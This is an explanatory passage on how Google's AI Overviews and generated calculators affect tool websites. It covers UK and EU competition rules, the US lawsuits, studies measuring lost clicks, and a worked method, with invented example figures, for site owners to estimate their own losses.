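Google is not allowed to punish a site for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* say, for example, that such a site should not lose its ordinary extracts. But this protection doesn't cover the AI features themselves, and Google sometimes places older features inside an overview. NewzDash, a firm that tracks news sites' visibility, found Top Stories inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of the US trending-news results that had Top Stories. Its chief executive expects sites that opt out to disappear from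 Top Stories when it appears inside an overview. Google hasn't confirmed this.

### What opting out does for a calculator

If a mortgage site excludes its calculator page, Google must stop using the page's explanation of fixed and variable rates in overviews and use another source. Similarly, if the site has compiled a table of lenders' fees that exists nowhere else, those fees should no longer appear as default values in a generated calculator.

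Exclusion stops Google from using text crawled from the site in an AI response, but a model that has already learned the repayment formula doesn't need that text. The instructions for Google's research prototype let the model write such logic itself. Google can therefore still show a working mortgage calculator above the site's link, even if the site opts out of everything.

Google's documentation doesn't settle the point for calculators, but its wording supports this reading. The help page says that content from other sites will remain in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". It describes exclusion as removing a site's own links and content, and doesn't say that an AI feature will stop appearing for a query.

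Under the UK rule, too, a publisher can withhold its own pages but cannot make Google take the calculator down. The CMA expects Google's controls to cover any service that produces a substantial amount of AI output "grounded on or otherwise using Search Content", meaning pages Google has crawled for Search. This is broad enough to include a generated interface that uses such pages.

Opting out of training wouldn't help a site much. The site can use Google-Extended to keep its pages out of future training, but the CMA does not require Google to remove material already added to its models. A formula that appears in thousands of other places would be in the training data anyway.

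Opting out therefore seems unwise for a site that offers only standard calculations. The generated calculator still appears, and the site gives up any chance of a link beside it. Rahul Jain, whose company Noble sells services for appearing in AI answers, has argued that opting out would hurt most publishers because it removes them from where people are looking. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but he is probably right about this kind of site.

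Opting out makes more sense when a page has data or explanations that Google can't easily find elsewhere. The CMA expects the rule to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment from Google, which assumes that Google would be worse off without their content. A news organisation may be able to threaten to withdraw its reporting, but a site that opts out its body mass index calculator can't stop Google from using the formula, which is widely available.

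Some critics think an opt-out is too weak even for publishers with valuable content. The competition scholars Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argue that it neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Some responses to the CMA's consultation warned that publishers might feel unable to opt out because overviews are so prominent. In January 2026, the CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. By June, after Google announced its latest changes to Search, the CMA was prepared to bring that work forward if necessary.

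### When Google puts its own tool first

A calculator site may instead complain that Google places its own tool above everyone else's. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, and it can be unlawful even if Google took nothing from the site.

The leading European case is Google Shopping. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for showing its own price-comparison service in a prominent box with pictures while its algorithms tended to push competing services down the results. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine on 10 September 2024.

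The Court found that Google's favouring of its own service was abusive because of the circumstances: rivals depended on visits from Google that they could not easily replace, users mostly looked at the first few results, and Google exempted its own service from the treatment that held its rivals back. It did not say that a dominant company may never favour its own service. The first two circumstances could well apply to a little-known converter site. The third is harder to establish, because Google could argue that a generated calculator is part of a search answer and not a separate service competing with the sites below it.

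The same problem arises under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law whose main obligations have applied to Google since March 2024. Article 6(5) forbids a designated "gatekeeper" from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Unlike in the Shopping case, the Commission does not have to show that the conduct harmed competition. The Act's preamble extends this rule to services embedded in search results if some users consider them distinct from or additional to the search engine.

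Few people would consider the answer to 15*5 a separate service. A character counter that does the same job as wordcounter.net is a stronger candidate, and a mortgage tool with sliders, saved scenarios and links to lenders would be stronger still. As generated tools become more capable, Google will find it harder to argue that they are only answers. The rule has already changed the results page in Europe, where it led Google to remove its Flights module.

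The Commission opened an investigation into Google's compliance with this rule in March 2024. A year later it took the preliminary view that Google favoured its own services, including shopping, hotel booking and financial results, by placing them at the top or giving them richer displays. Google replied that the changes the Commission wanted would make it harder for people to find things and would reduce traffic to European businesses. In January 2026, the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing.

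In December 2025, the Commission opened a separate case under the EU's general competition rules that does cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is investigating whether Google uses publishers' content without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. Google said the case could stifle innovation in a very competitive market. The worldwide opt-out now addresses part of the complaint about refusal, but not the one about payment. In its June decision, the CMA listed the case among the developments it was watching.

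Neither EU case began as a complaint about generated interfaces, which reached AI Overviews only later. It is unclear whether people in the European Economic Area (EEA) can get these interfaces in AI Overviews. AI Overviews have been available in several EEA countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, since March 2025, but when Google announced generative UI for them in August 2026, it did not say which countries would get it.

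In Britain, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, makes Google apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent ones from other companies. It covers the ranking and presentation of organic results, including those inside AI features.

After Google asked for room to experiment, the CMA agreed to exempt new search features from the equal-criteria duty while Google works out where to rank them, for no more than six months unless it approves an extension. It refused to exempt improvements to existing features automatically, so Google would have to apply for an exemption for those. If a site complained about a generated calculator, the site and Google could argue over whether the calculator is a new feature or an improvement to AI Overviews, and whether it is a "product" at all. The CMA has left possible rules on the fair treatment of specialised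 search services for later.

### Chegg and the American lawsuits

In the United States, companies have challenged Google through private lawsuits. Chegg, which sells study help by subscription, sued Google in the federal court in Washington in February 2025. It alleges "reciprocal dealing," meaning that Google makes companies supply content for its AI answers as a condition of appearing in Search, then uses that content to compete with them. The suit builds on the same court's August 2024 finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, filed a similar suit in September 2025.

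Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews lead people to use Search more and send visitors to a wider range of sites. Neither case had come to trial by the start of 2026. Any later rulings will be on the court's docket.

Chegg will also have to separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of chatbots. Its chief executive told investors in May 2023 that ChatGPT was hurting the company's growth, a year before Google released AI Overviews to the American public.

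Chegg is the company in these disputes most like a tool site, because students go there to get a problem solved. Google's practice quizzes and homework help now serve the same students. But Chegg filed its suit nine months before Google put generative UI into Search, and its argument depends on Google having used Chegg's content. The owner of a calculator that runs on a public formula could not easily argue that Google had used its content.

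That site would have to argue that Google unfairly favours its own tool, and American authorities have been less receptive to this argument than European ones. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Google for promoting its own content in search results and closed that part of the inquiry in January 2013. It concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve results for users, even if some competitors lost out. Google could make the same case for a mortgage calculator that appears as soon as someone asks for one.

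## Measuring the effect on clicks, up to December 2026

Researchers have measured fairly well how text-based AI Overviews affect visits to websites. The effect of generated interfaces, such as calculators, is harder to measure because the figures Google gives site owners don't separate these interfaces from other AI answers.

### Pew's figures and why they may mislead

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Pew Research Center, which first published them in July 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A panel of 900 US adults let Pew record their browsing in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked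 on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

The gap between 8% and 15% may reflect differences between the searches rather than the effect of the overview. Google shows overviews more often for questions and long queries. Someone who asks when the clocks change may only want a date, while someone who types the name of a shop usually wants its website. Gleason and colleagues had the same problem with direct answers, and most of the raw gap disappeared after matching and adjustment.

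Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits. For short searches that weren't questions, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared, though the gap narrowed as searches got longer. Adjustments like these can't fully capture what a person wanted, and the researchers make no causal claim.

They also collected the results pages again in April, by which time some had probably changed since the panel saw them. If a link had disappeared, a click on it wouldn't have counted as a click on a result. Both percentages are therefore probably too low, and the comparison between them is more useful than either alone.

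### An experiment that hid the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided the main problem by randomly assigning who saw overviews. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of participants in that group and the control group either noticed no change or weren't sure.

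On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 organic clicks per search, while people whose extension hid it made 0.61. So the overview reduced organic clicks by about 38%. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no organic click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overview caused the difference.

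In a later account of the revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. They found no change in clicks on advertisements or in how often people searched, and people without overviews did not find searching any harder.

AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of the searches. If they removed 0.23 clicks from each of those searches and none from the rest, they reduced total organic clicks by about 16%.

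Almost all of the loss was on pages where the overview came first, as it did in more than 80% of cases. On those pages, clicks on the highest organic result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, which is the study's most worrying result for a calculator site that ranks first. Overviews further down the page made no measurable difference, but Google chooses the position and may put them lower for searches where people would have clicked anyway.

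The participants were fairly active desktop Chrome users who had signed up for paid research. The effect could well be larger on phones, where an overview takes up more of the screen.

### Wikipedia before and after

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied the actual launch of AI Overviews rather than an experiment. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. The researchers compared how search visits to different language versions of the same Wikipedia articles changed between December 2023 and December 2024. They used about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number that exist in both English and French.

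This method is called difference-in-differences. If visits to the German article on volcanoes fall by 10% and visits to the English one fall by 15%, the 10% fall they share probably has a common cause, such as less interest in volcanoes, and only the extra 5 percentage points count as the effect. English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German ones and 4.82% relative to French ones, or about 100 million visits a month.

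These percentages are much smaller than 38% because they include searches that showed no overview and readers in countries that didn't have the feature. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States. If all the losses were among American readers, their search visits fell by about 13%, close to the 16% implied by the experiment. The American figure is probably a little lower, since Google launched overviews in other countries later in 2024.

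The researchers also used Japanese articles as the comparison, over a shorter period, and estimated a fall of 16.5%. They trust this figure less because the Japanese edition's audience is so different. Still, it shows that the choice of comparison can triple the estimate, even with hundreds of thousands of articles.

### Why a tool may have a different effect

All three studies measured text summaries. The most recent data, from the experiment, end in February 2026, six months before generative UI reached AI Overviews.

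A text summary can explain how mortgage repayments work, but it doesn't let the reader try different loans. Calculator pages therefore probably lost fewer clicks to text overviews than encyclopaedia articles did, so they may have more left to lose when the overview contains a working calculator. The 38% figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating the effect of generated interfaces, but the effect on any particular tool could be much larger, or close to zero if Google already showed its own version.

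### Google's reply

Google has rejected most studies that find large losses. According to PPC Land, it has objected to their methods, the periods they cover and the searches they include. These objections are fair for a comparison like Pew's, but much weaker against an experiment that randomly assigned people and observed their everyday searches.

Google has also argued that overviews send websites better visitors. Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on the sites they clicked through to and how often they left straight away, and found no difference between the two groups.

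Google's Nick Fox said in July 2026 that AI features in Search send websites billions of clicks a week. *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) pointed out that outsiders couldn't check this. Google repeated the claim on 1 December in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026). The figure may well be right, but it doesn't show how many clicks websites would have received without the AI features. According to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, as many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website.

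The December announcement also claimed that half of the sites that appear in AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. This, too, could be true even if those sites had lost many of their clicks. Suppose 1,000 people search for something and 40 of them click on a site's link. Google then adds an overview that cites the site in 200 of those searches, and the site gets 6 clicks from the overview and 14 from its ordinary link. Its click-through rate is 3% in the overview and 2% overall, but its total clicks have fallen from 40 to 20.

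Early checks by outsiders were less favourable than Google's figure. Southern (2026) reports in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* that the combined click-through rate from AI features across ten sites was under half the rate from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026) reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that the AI rate was usually lower on the sites he checked. All of those sites appeared more often in AI features in the second of the two periods he compared, but the click-through rate fell on most of them. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that other site owners shared rates equal to or better than those from ordinary search. None of these is a representative sample, so they don't disprove Google's claim.

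On 15 October, Google also announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). This could help sites that an overview cites. But citations accounted for only about 8% of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which took place before the change. Citations would have to bring in several times as many visitors to make up for the loss.

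### What Search Console shows

Site owners can see some of this in Search Console, Google's free reporting service. Google added a report on AI features in June 2026, but the report did not include click data until December.

| Date | What Google provided |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | Impressions in AI features, at first for some UK sites |
| 31 August 2026 | The same report for sites worldwide |
| 1 December 2026 | Clicks and click-through rates, starting to reach sites worldwide |
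| To follow | Groups of related queries, and a figure for "AI impression share" |

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes a first version that showed site owners how often their pages appeared in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date. According to Digital Applied (2026), the records appear to begin on 18 May, which gives three months of data from before generative UI reached AI Overviews.

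Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* first described the August release as available to everyone, then added a correction that it was "not fully live yet".

Google added clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console two days before a UK rule took effect requiring it to give publishers engagement figures. Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google will group queries by topic rather than show them individually, because many are unique and could reveal who made them. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that the query groups and impression share are still to come.

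None of the categories Google has announced separates generated interfaces from ordinary AI Overviews. A site with a pH chart can see that Google showed its link in AI features 5,000 times, but not whether the link appeared beside a paragraph or an interactive scale. Digital Applied noted in June that the report didn't separate AI Overviews from AI Mode either.

Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* counts an appearance only when an AI feature shows a link to the site. If Google generates a mortgage calculator without linking to a particular site that offers one, that site's AI report records no appearance, even if someone used Google's calculator instead of visiting the site. The lost visit would show up only in the ordinary search report, as fewer clicks on the same number of impressions.

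Query groups might help a little. If one covered loan calculations, the site's owner could follow that topic over time, but the group would still include only searches in which an AI feature linked to the site.

### An estimate a site could make

A site that offers several kinds of tool can use the method of the Wikipedia study. It needs one group of pages that generated interfaces are likely to affect and another that they probably won't. Formula tools and data-based tools can serve as these two groups, respectively. The owner adds up each group's clicks in the ordinary Search Console report, before and after Google's announcement of 19 August.

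The numbers below are invented. They cover eight weeks on each side of that date.

| Invented example | Clicks, 24 June to 18 August | Clicks, 19 August to 13 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula tools | 50,000 | 35,000 | −30% |
| Data-based tools | 20,000 | 18,000 | −10% |

Clicks to the formula tools fell by 20 percentage points more than clicks to the data-based tools. If both had fallen at the same rate, the formula tools would have received 45,000 clicks instead of 35,000. The estimated loss is 10,000 clicks, or about 22% of the expected 45,000.

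The click counts for both periods should come from the same source. Southern (2026), in *Google Explains How To Find Search Traffic In Analytics & Logs*, reports that some visits from Google arrive without any record of where they came from, so a site's own count will differ from Search Console's. Stopping on 13 October also avoids the link changes of 15 October and a burst of false clicks in November that could hide a real fall. Haynes (2026), in *November Click Spikes In Google Search Console Are Bot Traffic*, traced those clicks to automated visits.

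### What else could explain the 20 points

The estimate assumes that clicks to both groups would have changed by the same percentage if Google had done nothing. The school calendar could make this assumption wrong. Many students go back to school in late August, so a test-preparation tool with its own question data will get more clicks just as the summer house-buying season ends and a mortgage calculator gets fewer. That would make the formula tools' loss look larger than it was. If the formula tools were for school mathematics, the new term would instead raise their clicks and hide some of the loss.

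The owner can check for a seasonal effect by repeating the calculation for the same weeks in 2025. Suppose clicks to the formula tools fell by 12% in those weeks and clicks to the data-based tools fell by 2%. That 10-point difference would look seasonal, which would reduce the estimate from 20 points to 10.

Changes to Google's ranking can also affect one group more than the other. A simple converter page with little text may drop several places after an update that doesn't affect a page of original data. Google publishes the dates of its ranking updates, and Search Console shows each page's average position, so an owner can check whether a drop coincides with an update. Google also changed its site reputation policy in August, according to the blog archive beside its *Deeper insights into your Search generative AI and property group performance* (2026). The policy covers pages that outside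 companies place on well-known sites to benefit from those sites' ranking, so it could affect a calculator that a news site hosts for a partner.

Looking at impressions and click-through rates separately helps explain a drop in clicks. If the formula pages still get a million impressions but their click-through rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, something on the results page is probably taking the clicks. If the rate stays at 5% but impressions fall by 30%, fewer people are searching or Google is showing the pages less often.

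People may be searching less because they ask a chatbot instead. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) followed 45,386 US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Households that started using ChatGPT made more conventional searches at first, but about five months later they made fewer, by about 39% of their earlier average. Visits from conventional search to online tools and software also appeared to fall after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts, but the evidence is weak. ChatGPT can work out a loan payment more easily than it can supply a lender's private data, so its growth, like generative UI, could reduce visits to formula-based tools more than to data-based ones.

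Steady impressions with a lower click-through rate still wouldn't prove that a generated calculator caused the drop. Google began expanding whole AI Overviews automatically at the end of August, less than two weeks after the announcement. A long text overview pushes the links down just as a calculator does, and the two changes fall almost entirely in the same eight weeks.

Google doesn't disclose which searches trigger a generated tool, which makes this harder to resolve. If it generates tools only for searches that used to bring in 5% of the formula pages' clicks, those tools can explain at most 5 points of the fall, not 20. The comparison group may also be affected, because Google could be showing interactive answers for some of the data-based topics, and the estimate would then be too low. Owners can search for their main queries every week, keep screenshots, and compare pages whose queries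 bring up a tool with pages whose queries don't.

Because the rollout began on 19 August and was gradual, its effect should have grown over time. Suppose the share of searchers with access rose steadily from zero to half over the eight weeks. On average, a quarter would have had access, accounting for about 11,250 of the 45,000 expected clicks. To cause the whole loss of 10,000, generated tools would have had to take 89% of these searchers' clicks, more than twice the effect that Agarwal and Sen found for text. A loss this large so early would probably have another cause, at least in part. A sudden drop on 19 August would be even less likely to come from the tools alone.

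A site that publishes the same calculators in English and another language has a better comparison. Google has announced generative UI only in English, so the German version of a loan calculator should not have been affected by it, but would have faced many of the same ranking updates. School terms and housing markets still differ between countries, and the Japanese result for Wikipedia shows how much such differences can matter. The owner can also test the comparison by repeating the calculation with a false starting date, such as 19 June, using only data from before the real one. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran a similar test and found no significant effect. If a site finds a large apparent effect in June, clicks to its two groups were already diverging before the real starting date.

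An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could adapt Agarwal and Sen's extension to hide only the interactive part of an overview for half of the participants, then compare the two groups' clicks on the calculators listed below the overview. They would need many more participants if generated tools are still rare. Google could run the same test on a far larger scale, because it already decides who gets a generated interface.
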